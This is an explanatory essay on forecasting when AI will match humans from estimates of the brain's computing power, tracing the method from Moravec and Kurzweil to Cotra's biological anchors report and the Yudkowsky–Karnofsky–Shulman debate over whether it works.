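# From Moravec and Kurzweil to Biological Anchors: Forecasting AI from the Brain's Computing Power

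## How a brain estimate becomes a forecast date

One way to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. The forecaster then works out when somebody could buy that much computing, based on how fast its price is falling. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, was doing this by the mid-1970s and presented the method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same method in a 1998 paper on superintelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to many more readers with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

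The best-known recent version is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Readers usually call it the "biological anchors" report because it starts from quantities in biology. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander thought it was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast when machines would match human abilities, while Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. In practice she used a narrower target, which a 2022 visual summary of her report by the research organisation Epoch AI describes as a single AI model such that running many copies of it would have "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as that revolution. The summary's author suspected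 that Cotra would have used the same biological starting points under a somewhat different definition, so the choice of target may matter less than it seems.

### The four steps

1. **Estimate the brain's operations per second.** Nobody can read this number off a brain. One approach is to count neurons, connections and signals and multiply them together, as Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, did for his upper figure. Another is to find a piece of the nervous system whose job a computer program already does, note how much computing the program needs, and scale up to the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did this with the retina and programs for robot vision. Either way the forecaster supposes that the brain resembles a computer closely enough for the comparison to mean something. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level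 hardware*, a 2015 piece from a project that studies AI forecasting, left the extent of the resemblance open and worked out what would follow from it.

2. **Assume that people can make a machine with that much computation about as able as a brain.** Forecasters have held this with different degrees of confidence. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared AI with heavier-than-air flight, where a bad design with a strong engine gets off the ground and better designs come afterwards: "With enough power anything will fly." Bostrom treated software as a separate problem and looked to neuroscience for help with it. Kurzweil allowed the software about nine years more than the hardware, in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes.

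3. **Extend the trend in the price of computing.** The usual name for the trend is Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. Density is not quite what a forecaster needs. Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, and he doubted that it had much predictive power more than about fifteen years ahead.

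4. **Read off the year when the required amount is affordable.**

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that doing a brain's work takes 10^18 operations per second, that $1,000 today buys a computer that does 10^15, and that the amount $1,000 buys doubles every two years. The gap is a factor of a thousand, or almost exactly ten doublings, so a $1,000 computer would match the brain estimate in twenty years.

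Now suppose that the estimate was ten times too low and the job really takes 10^19. The shortfall becomes a factor of ten thousand, or 13.3 doublings, and the wait grows from 20 years to 26.6. In general:

wait = T × log2(R / C)

where T is the doubling time, R is the rate of computation that the job requires, and C is the rate that the budget buys today. R sits inside a logarithm, so multiplying it by ten always adds 3.3 doublings, however large R was to begin with. If computing doubles every year, that is 3.3 years. If it doubles every eighteen months, it is five. Bostrom, who considered both of those doubling times, accordingly wrote that a tenfold increase in his upper estimate would add only "three to five years".

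Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and the method's best-known critic, gives a similar remark to an imaginary Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In this dialogue, whose first scene is set in 1988, Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years, which assumes that computing power doubles about once a year. The real Moravec later gave a doubling time of eighteen months for the 1980s. At that rate, the two errors would move the date by ten years, which is still not much for a hundredfold mistake.

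An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date far more, because the whole wait is proportional to T. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every four years instead of every two, the twenty years in the example become forty.

### What the margin covers

The method looks robust because, if the price trend holds, a forecaster can name a decade without knowing the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten, or even a hundred. Two brain estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand are about ten doublings apart, which moves the forecast date by ten years at the fastest pace Bostrom considered.

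But this only protects against errors in the brain estimate. In step two, the simple form of the argument assumes that a machine needs as much computation as the brain performs. This amounts to setting k to 1 in R = k × B, where R is the computation the machine needs and B is the brain estimate. If machines are less efficient than brains and k is 10 or 100, each factor of ten delays the date by a few years, as before. This assumes that such a k exists, meaning that researchers know how to turn enough computation into ability. If they don't, the price of computing could fall past the required level without a capable machine appearing. If they find much better designs than the brain's, k could be a small fraction, and the machine could arrive well before the forecast date. Forecasters can't tell from computing prices which of these cases holds.

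John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, raised both possibilities immediately. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that existing computers could reach that level if people programmed them well enough.

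Cotra's 2020 report also assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, lists this assumption in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his lay summary of the report, among the reasons the report's forecast date for transformative AI might be too early. A laboratory also has to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest of all, find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters.

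### Rates and totals, running and training

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. A number of FLOP is a total, like distance, while FLOP/s is a rate, like speed. The two are easy to confuse because writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" loosely. Moravec used another rate, MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second; an instruction is only roughly comparable to a FLOP. AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine moves information through a network. People describe large differences between estimates in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

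A brain estimate is a rate, so it bears most directly on running compute, the operations per second needed to operate a finished system. With current methods, producing that system first requires training it, which Karnofsky describes as a massive amount of trial and error. A neural network starts in a random state, guesses at an example (such as whether a photo shows a cat or a dog), is given the right answer, and adjusts its internal wiring a little. It repeats this with new examples, perhaps a million times. Training compute is the total number of operations in this process, measured in FLOP.

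Training a system can take far more computation than running it. In the invented example, a $1,000 computer does 10^18 operations per second after twenty years. If the system must first learn from a billion seconds of experience, about 32 years, at that rate, training takes 10^27 operations. One $1,000 computer would need the full 32 years. A thousand of them, for $1 million, would finish in twelve days if the work divided up perfectly. If the system needed a thousand times as much experience, finishing in twelve days would take $1 billion worth of computers. The brain estimate is the same in all these cases, so it doesn't determine how much experience the system would need.

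Moravec saw part of this in 1998. He noted that a robot's learning can be copied, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. He imagined factory supercomputers, with perhaps a thousand times the power of a robot's own processor, that would learn once and pass the results to any number of cheap machines. But the date he forecast was when a cheap machine would have enough power to run the result. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) instead based its forecast on the total computation needed for training, calculated by multiplying the brain-derived rate by other factors.

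### Affordable to whom

Step four also requires an assumption about how much someone will spend on the computer, and Moravec changed his several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says that in the mid-1970s he had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, at a few billion dollars. By the end of that decade it was clear that no such project was coming, and he thought of a supercomputer, if people would put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he moved to a $10,000 computer, then in the 1990s to a $1,000 one. Other things being equal, a smaller budget means a later date.

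The budget can matter more than the brain estimate. In the invented example, a buyer with $1,000 waits twenty years, a buyer with $100,000 waits less than seven, and a buyer with $1 million can already afford the machine. Real forecasts drawn from *Mind Children* vary in the same way. Yudkowsky takes a date of about 2010 from the book, for supercomputers, while Moravec's own account gives 2020 or 2030, for a $10,000 computer.

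Moravec set the threshold at $1,000 because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. He argued in 1998 that no one would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people are available. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, checked this reasoning by converting the price into an hourly cost. A $1,000 "brain" that lasts a few years and works forty hours a week costs about $0.16 an hour, and it could earn at least several hundred times that. If so, the threshold is much too strict, since a far more expensive machine would also pay for itself.

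The forecast date also depends on whose computer sets the pace of research. Bostrom distinguished the world's best supercomputers from the machines that AI researchers can get, and allowed for a gap of up to a decade between them. The economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on the point in Hanson and Moravec (1998), a published exchange about the paper. Hanson observed that if progress depends on the median researcher's computer, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

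Cotra assumes that the buyer is the largest project anyone would fund. Epoch AI reports that she capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, citing precedents such as the Manhattan Project. This budget is much closer to Moravec's Apollo programme than to his personal computer.

### The works and the dispute

Cotra drew on the analysis of the brain in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020.

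| Year | Author | Work | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Moravec | *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* | Gap in processing power between computers of the day and nervous systems; time needed to close it |
| 1988 | Moravec | *Mind Children* | Brain's operations per second, scaled up from the retina by number of neurons; year of affordability |
| 1998 | Moravec | *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* | Brain's equivalent in MIPS, scaled up from the retina by volume; year when $1,000 buys it |
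| 1998 | Bostrom | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | Operations per second to simulate a brain; years when supercomputers reach that rate |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Brain's calculations per second; year when $1,000 buys them |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* | The same two quantities, recalculated |
| 2015 | AI Impacts | *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* and related work | Price of hardware that performs like a brain; brain's performance in TEPS |
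| 2020 | Carlsmith | *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | FLOP/s sufficient to match the brain at its tasks |
| 2020 | Cotra | *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* | Total FLOP to train a transformative model; year when a project could afford them |

Cotra circulated her report as a draft and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". Since then, people have argued less about the draft's individual figures than about whether this kind of forecast can work at all. Yudkowsky holds that the report repeats Moravec's mistake, because nobody knows how much computation a mind requires at a given level of knowledge about how to build one. Others hold that the method was sound and that Cotra improved it. Alexander leans this way in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and blames her late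 dates mainly on one input, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for training.

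## The case that the 2020 report repeats an old mistake

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a series of conversations, most of them invented, between himself and people who forecast AI from biology. His opponents are Moravec in 1988, Kurzweil in about 2004, somebody on the internet in about 2006, and, in 2020, a character called OpenPhil who speaks for Cotra's report. Yudkowsky wrote nearly all the lines on both sides, so his opponents' replies are his reconstructions. He groups the four because they reason alike, and he offers evidence only of that similarity, since he doesn't trace citations from one to the next.

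### Four attempts at one method

Each of the four picks a quantity of computation in biology and treats it as a guide to what AI will need. Moravec and Kurzweil used the operations per second of one brain. The third forecaster, whom Yudkowsky doesn't name, added up the computation that nervous systems did during evolution and got something like 10^43 operations. Cotra, as Yudkowsky describes her method, estimated how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a brain-sized neural network would have, then how many examples it would take to train one, and then how much computation the training would take.

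Each new forecaster can explain why the last attempt failed. The man who estimated evolution's computation says that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run an intelligence and forgot the computation needed to produce it. OpenPhil says that evolution is a wasteful way to produce intelligence and that training a neural network takes less computation. Yudkowsky grants that an argument can have a single flaw and work once somebody fixes it, so the old failures justify some scepticism but don't settle the matter. He objects that each fix replaces one biological number with another, when nobody has established that any biological number can be used to predict what a machine will need.

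Much of the support for this complaint comes from the history of AI methods. When Moravec was writing, a programmer who wanted a computer to play chess wrote a program that searched through possible moves, and then ran it. Nobody expected to spend millions of times as much computation on a separate training phase. Even in 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, averaged together 107 models, because there was no standard way to improve a single model by using more computation. So Moravec could have been very careful and still left out training. By 2020, training was the obvious thing to count. If the methods change again, parameters and training examples may also turn out to be the wrong things to count, and a forecaster would only learn this afterwards.

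In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that the report doesn't depend on today's methods lasting. He quoted Cotra's statement that her median could be useful even if transformative AI came by a very different path, because by the time somebody can afford the path whose cost she estimated, somebody may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. (In a separate essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the figures as bounds on the date.) His correction about methods is fair, but it only works if the path she costed would lead to transformative AI at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, because he suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

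Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about how soon the methods would change. Yudkowsky was sure that if AI arrived around 2040, it would use a method that Cotra didn't know how to apply, though he allowed that AI arriving earlier might use a known one. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on a new paradigm by 2040, because neural networks had been a contender throughout the field's history and deep learning, the modern way of training large ones, had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander judged that no such shift had happened yet. He considered the move around 2024 to letting models compute for longer while they answer, but decided it was too small to count. Others could judge its size differently, but so far Alexander's assessment favours Karnofsky.

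### Three factors, one graph

Underneath the history, Yudkowsky has a more general argument about why the method can't produce a date. He says the arrival of AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which rises over time and which anyone can graph;
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms, which also rises but which nobody knows how to measure;
- how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

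In symbols, let H(t) be the hardware available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and N(K) the hardware needed by people who know that much. AI becomes possible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ N(K(t))

N falls as knowledge grows and H rises, so the two lines should cross, and Yudkowsky is willing to predict that AI will come eventually. He would need N and K to say when, and neither can be derived from the brain. In his view, Moravec only graphed H and drew a flat line across it at the brain's operations per second.

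In the invented example from the last section, computing power doubles every two years and the wait is twenty years. That wait can change greatly even if the brain estimate stays the same. If better methods also halve the requirement every two years, the wait drops to ten years. If the requirement at today's level of knowledge is actually a million times the brain estimate, the wait is about thirty years with those better methods and sixty without them.

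Alexander, in *Biological Anchors*, illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to forecast space travel. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist supposes that a ship will too once it is as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship lengths were doubling about every eighteen years. Alexander admits to fudging the numbers, including the Moon's size, so that the forecast comes out at 2052, the median year in Cotra's report. The trend in ship size was real, but building a spaceship depended on somebody working out rockets.

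Alexander then gives the obvious reply that computation and understanding can substitute for each other, unlike ship size and rocketry. People with no idea how to design a mind could in principle re-run evolution on a big enough computer, and they would need less computation as they learned more. On this view, learning how to build AI means finding ways to use less computation for something already possible. Cotra's report accounts for this by assuming that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years.

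Yudkowsky doesn't think this term fixes the method. By his reckoning, a steady halving would imply that programmers using only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional at Go in 2016, with just 8 to 16 times as much computation. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep.

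Cotra replied in the comments under the essay by explaining what she means by a compute requirement. She imagines a team about the size of AlphaGo's that, in a given year, gets a sum of money and two to five years to work on a task. The team can buy any amount of computation at that year's prices, even more than exists in the world. The smallest sum that would let the team succeed measures how hard the task is that year, and the share it would spend on computation is the compute requirement. By this definition, she thought a good team could have reached AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more computation, though she wasn't sure how much more.

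Her definition weakens the Go example, because the imaginary team has time to invent new techniques and isn't limited to those of 2006. It also shows that she tried to estimate the third factor on Yudkowsky's list rather than overlooking it. But that factor is very hard to estimate for transformative AI, because someone has to guess what researchers could do with a budget larger than the world economy on a task nobody has ever done.

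### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky points out that the brain uses about 20 watts of power, yet we shouldn't expect AI to arrive when engineers learn to supply 20 watts to a computer. He says the argument from the brain's computation is no better, because it also assumes that a machine will need a similar amount of a resource that the brain uses. The energy argument obviously fails because we know how differently bodies and chips use energy. We don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will, and he thinks the computation argument looks plausible only because of this ignorance.

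He points to one specific difference between brains and chips. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must complete a moment of perception in no more than about a hundred successive steps. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a thousand parallel operations by doing them in turn, but a parallel machine can't always do successive steps at the same time, so some jobs that take a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip much less.

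Neither the brain's energy use nor Moravec's estimate of its computing power has worked so far as a threshold for human-level AI. Computers have drawn more than the brain's 20 watts since the 1940s. Yudkowsky says that supercomputers reached Moravec's figure, 10^13 operations per second, in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

Computation predicts performance much better than energy does when machines run the same program. If two computers run the same chess program and carry out the same operations, they play the same moves, even if one draws ten times the power. If they draw the same power but one is a hundred times faster, the faster one can search further and will usually play better. Energy matters here only because it lets the machine carry out operations. Karnofsky makes roughly this point when he says he would expect extra power to be useful mainly for extra computation.

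But the forecast has to compare a brain with a machine. They run different programs, and computation is a poorer guide when the programs differ. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who assisted Cotra with her report, described tests on chess programs. A team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, but no realistic amount of extra computation would have brought the old programs up to the standard of 2015. If two chess programs can differ that much in how well they use computation, a brain and a neural network could differ far more.

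Karnofsky listed the conditions under which he would accept a forecast based on watts. The measure of power would have to exclude waste, and AI would have to improve steadily as that measure rose. AI should have shown insect-like abilities at around insect-level power, and it should be starting to succeed at vision and speech just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There should also be no better measure available. He thinks computation meets these conditions.

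The insect condition matters most because it compares animals with machines directly. Yudkowsky uses the same kind of test against Moravec in his 1988 scene, arguing that if enough hardware made ability easy, the supercomputers of the day should have done better at matching a spider's agility and vision. Cotra's report has a more favourable example. She compared DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft with a honeybee and found that they used similar amounts of computation and seemed about equally impressive. Alexander couldn't work out what they were supposed to be equally impressive at.

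To settle whether the analogy holds, someone would have to score a wide range of animals and machines on tasks that both perform, then plot the scores against operations per second and against watts. If animals and machines fell along one line for operations but not for watts, the analogy would fail. This would be hard to do well because, even for the human brain, Carlsmith's estimates run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and that much uncertainty would make a loose fit hard to distinguish from no fit.

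There is also reason to expect some connection between the brain's use of computation and AI's in advance. Karnofsky thinks scientists are more likely to match the brain's use of computation, which is a software problem, than its use of power. Similarly, he keeps the evolution count as a relevant number, though not as a median, because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. A commenter on his reply added that AI researchers study the brain and borrow from it, so the two designs aren't independent. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the gap between them is a factor of ten or a billion.

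### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also cites a half-joking rule, which he credits to Charles Platt, that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years from when the forecast is made. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050. If forecasters arrive at thirty years whatever method they use, they probably chose that number because it sounds reasonable and adjusted their calculations to match.

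Alexander worked out the intervals for several well-known forecasts in *Biological Anchors*. The table adds one of Yudkowsky's own.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |

Three of the five forecasts are well short of thirty years. Vinge, a science fiction writer, did predict exactly thirty, but he cited Platt's rule in the same speech, and Yudkowsky suspects that he chose the number as a joke at his own expense. Vinge also said in the speech that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range of 12 to 37 years. Some of the other dates are questionable too. Kurzweil's 2023 is when he expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware, and commenters on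 Yudkowsky's essay found Moravec predicting human equivalence "in 40 years" in *Mind Children*.

Yudkowsky concedes the 1999 forecast in the essay, attributing it to "a certain teenaged futurist": "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020; nanowar, before 2015." (A seed AI is one that improves itself.) He counts this as another failure of the same trick. To his credit, he refuses to argue that his own failure means nobody else can succeed.

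The evidence from a larger set of forecasts is mixed. AI Impacts had collected past predictions of when AI would arrive, and Matthew Barnett, another commenter, plotted them with a line for Platt's law. He thought the law held up fairly well for something half in jest. Karnofsky disagreed, saying a proper trend line would put a 2020 forecast more than thirty years out. Barnett then ran a regression and found that Karnofsky was right. When he dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cut he called arbitrary, the line moved closer to Platt's, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. So forecasters do tend to place AI a few decades away, but these data don't show that they favor thirty years in particular.

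It isn't clear how much a better fit would have proved. In the formula from the last section, if the requirement is fixed and prices keep falling on trend, the forecast date doesn't change, so the wait shrinks by one year every year. If computing power doubles every eighteen months and the budget stays the same, the wait could be as long in 2020 as in 1988 only if the requirement had grown about 2.6 million times. Cotra's requirement had grown greatly, mainly because she counted training. People who think training belongs in the calculation will see that as a correction, while those who think the calculation is meaningless will see it as a way of getting back to thirty years, and a fit to Platt's law can't show who is right.

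Yudkowsky hints at the second reading when he wonders which adjustable inputs let the model arrive so neatly at thirty years. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away, and that several people he knew had used the same report to reach fifteen or less. This shows that the report didn't push everyone to thirty years, but also how much room the inputs left. In a forum thread called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge recalled Cotra's as the only Open Philanthropy report with a median of about thirty years. That counts a little against the idea that the organisation steered its authors to a shared estimate, although the same commenter agreed that about thirty years was a fair summary of what it believed in 2020.

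### Whether it has never worked

Yudkowsky says of the method, "It's never worked." But when he wrote this in 2021, few of the method's forecasts had come due. Moravec's date of 2010 had passed, if that was his date, and so had Yudkowsky's own. Kurzweil's date of 2023 was still two years away. The man who counted evolution's computation had concluded only that AI wasn't coming soon, which was hardly a failure by 2021. One or two misses can't show that a method never works, so Yudkowsky's criticism has to rest on his arguments about the three factors and the 20 watts.

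Karnofsky thinks that Moravec did well. In 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about, and compared with that, a forecast of 2010 to 2020 looks impressive to him. He says this even though his own median was around 2060, which would make Moravec at least forty years early. He adds that Yudkowsky should be more impressed still, since Yudkowsky expects AI sooner than he does. (Yudkowsky did think the report's dates were too late, but that is a separate claim.)

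This reply is weak because it judges one forecast by another. In 2026 Alexander put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. If that range is right, a forecast of AI by 2010, made twenty-two years ahead, was too early by between seventeen and nearly forty years. Using the method is still better than ignoring the question, but an error that large suggests it isn't very precise.

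Christiano made a related objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should say what they are comparing it with, and he thought forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well against the alternatives. Oliver Habryka replied that people can often tell a method is bad without being able to describe a better one. Yudkowsky's own alternative was to expect at most about two years' warning, and perhaps less.

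## The case that the method was sound and the report improved it

The method's defenders couldn't cite its short track record as support either. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, defended the method by comparing the inputs to AI research and arguing that a forecaster should concentrate on the one that had changed most.

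### The input that grew most

Shulman counted three inputs to AI progress: computation, researchers' labour, and time, since some steps can only follow others. Over the field's history, computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. Extra computation improves programs directly, and it also lets researchers run more experiments and try methods that work only at a large scale. He thought that, under plausible ways of dividing up past progress, hardware growth had contributed more than labour growth. A forecaster should therefore model all three inputs but spend most of the effort on computation.

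The argument depends on how much an order of magnitude of labour contributes to progress relative to one of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that computation grew by ten orders of magnitude and labour by two. If an order of magnitude of either helps equally, computation accounts for five-sixths of their combined contribution. Labour would match it only if each order of magnitude of labour were worth five of computation.

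This doesn't yet give a date, because nobody knows how much computation AI needs. Shulman dealt with this uncertainty by setting rough upper and lower limits and giving each order of magnitude between them a roughly equal chance. For the upper limit, he argued that the amount of computation evolution used mostly rules out extremely high requirements, especially as human engineers have advantages that evolution lacked. For the lower limit, he thought a system smaller than an insect's brain was less likely to be enough.

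Suppose fifteen orders of magnitude separate the computing power used by today's largest projects from an amount that would surely be more than enough. If spending rises quickly and projects cross six of them in the next decade, the chance of success in that decade is 6/15, or 40%. If spending then levels off and falling prices add only one more per decade, the chance in each later decade is under 7%. Shulman put a lot of his probability on the coming decade or so for this reason, and he expected the yearly chance to fall later if Moore's law ended.

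Adam Shimi, who took Yudkowsky's side in the thread, objected to the lower limit. He argued that insects show what evolution could build with an insect's brain, but a cleverer designer might get far more out of the same resources. If so, AI could arrive without another tenfold increase in computing power, and no one could tell from a graph of computing power that it was close.

Shulman also thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, and neither he nor Kurzweil had foreseen how much the fall in computing prices would slow. But the AI boom was happening at roughly the amounts of computation Moravec had pointed to. Gwern, another commenter, added that Moravec had treated cheap hardware as a prerequisite for serious research. This reading makes Moravec's forecast easier to defend but less informative, because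 it sets no limit on how long the research may take once the hardware is available.

Cotra's report arguably deserves the same credit. Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the report had predicted the current AI boom and "nailed the scaling hypothesis", the idea that neural networks keep getting more capable as people make them bigger and train them for longer.

### Slow labour, growing knowledge

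Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Shulman had drawn the wrong conclusion from the slow growth of labour. Labour determines how fast knowledge accumulates, so a field with a constant number of researchers still makes discoveries every year, and its knowledge can grow a great deal. Comparing the growth rates of hardware and labour would give those researchers no credit for their discoveries. Shulman's list of inputs includes time, which could account for this accumulation, but his comparison doesn't measure it.

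Kosoy proposed testing whether alpha-beta pruning, the classic search method of chess programs, could match AlphaGo if given a reasonable amount of extra computation. Another test was whether a chatbot in the style of Eliza, a 1960s program that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

Shulman agreed that if computation and labour had always risen together, nobody could tell from the trend which mattered more. But he thought other evidence could separate them, including experiments with old and new software, shocks to the supply of computing, and data on how well computation and labour each predict the results of individual papers. He said that, on this evidence, hardware tended to account for more of the improvement, particularly if one includes in its contribution the software that researchers invented only because better hardware had arrived.

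Mark Xu, another commenter, offered a model that would explain Kosoy's examples. In his model, more computation improves each algorithm only within a certain range, and new algorithms mostly extend that range. Old and new algorithms perform similarly within the old one's range, so Xu thought it reasonable to credit most of the progress to computation even though the new algorithms "unlocked" it.

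Kosoy pointed out that this assumes researchers always find the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it appears. How Xu divides the credit therefore matters less than whether they find it that soon. She was also suspicious of the assumption that one smooth curve connects computation to performance across very different algorithms. Xu said the main difficulty was estimating how much computation transformative AI would take with 2020 methods. He acknowledged that this estimate could be wrong in the same way as an estimate in watts.

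### Old and new programs on old and new computers

Chess offers unusually good data on this, because people have written chess programs for decades and can score them all on one scale, the Elo rating. After a discussion with Shulman, Christiano proposed an experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He wanted to separate software that is simply better from software that only suits bigger computers, which takes two matches:

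- Run an old program on a computer of its day, and find how little computation a new program needs to beat it. This measures pure improvement.
- Run a new program on a modern computer, and find how much computation the old program needs to catch up. This measures improvement plus adaptation to bigger machines.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a researcher who posts as Hippke had already done most of the first half by simulating 10,000 matches with Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, slowed down to imitate older machines. On an ordinary desktop chip from 1994, Stockfish would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer in 1997. The newer software was worth at most two to three orders of magnitude of computation, or a little over ten years of hardware progress, and its advantage shrank on the slowest machines.

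Christiano took his factor of about fifty for the 1995 championship from Hippke's graphs. He compared it with the gain from hardware, which would have cut the cost of the winner's computing by a factor of far more than a thousand.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first ran Stockfish against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but Stockfish won all thousand games, so he couldn't measure the gap. He then compared the Stockfish versions of 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while a good desktop processor had become only about eight times faster at running the program. The eightfold speed-up closed 30% to 50% of the gap in Elo points, so algorithms accounted for the other 50% to 70%. Hippke tested only fast games, though he expected the result to hold for slower ones.

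So hardware looks far more important by the standard of 1995, and software somewhat more important by the standard of 2021. Charlie Steiner, in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote down a rough equation that would produce this pattern. Ignoring constants, he took a program's rating to be log(log C) + t, where C is computation and t is time, which stands in for software progress. If computation grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, then:

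rate of improvement = 1/t + 1

The 1/t term comes from hardware and shrinks over time, while the constant 1 comes from software. Steiner was only judging by the look of the graph. But if he's roughly right, hardware's large share of past progress is weak evidence about its share of future progress, which Shulman's argument depends on.

Shulman answered that new algorithms also run badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software work consists of adapting to bigger machines. A commenter on Christiano's proposal gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that uses a neural network. It plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, which older programs can't do even on large clusters. The commenter thought this was mainly because new hardware had made neural networks practical. Another commenter doubted that chess could stand in for AI in general. That commenter argued that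 people study chess because its progress has been long and steady, while on some problems a single paper has cut the computation needed by twenty orders of magnitude.

I don't think the chess results are enough to establish Shulman's ranking. But they do show that software progress can be gradual and measurable, as it needs to be for a forecaster to include it.

Jacob Cannell agreed with Shulman that hardware was important and that Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. But he thought that affordable computers were close to matching the brain and that both were near physical limits, so little uncertainty about hardware remained. He thought most of the uncertainty was now in software, where the important advances change how performance scales. This is a serious problem for Shulman's advice, because the input that has changed most isn't necessarily the one that makes the date uncertain. Cannell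 also criticized Cotra for spreading her probability over many anchors, most of which he thought had little grounding in engineering. Readers could adjust the weights, but he expected most to look only at the default median.

### What a bound on the date requires

Karnofsky conceded much of this. He thought transformative AI almost certainly wouldn't come from the brute-force training that Cotra modeled, and that computation probably wasn't the only obstacle. Cotra's model, unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major factor that affects the temperature, leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He therefore used it to estimate the date by which the absence of transformative AI would be surprising, rather than to pinpoint the year it would arrive.

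This relies on Cotra's argument that somebody will take an affordable path or find a cheaper one. In symbols:

P(AI by year y) ≥ P(path works) × P(affordable by y) × P(everything else ready by y)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. "Everything else" covers training data, researchers and somebody willing to pay. With invented chances of 70%, 80% and 90%, the product is about 50%, and other paths can only raise it. The forecaster doesn't have to know which path researchers will take, which is the great attraction of a bound.

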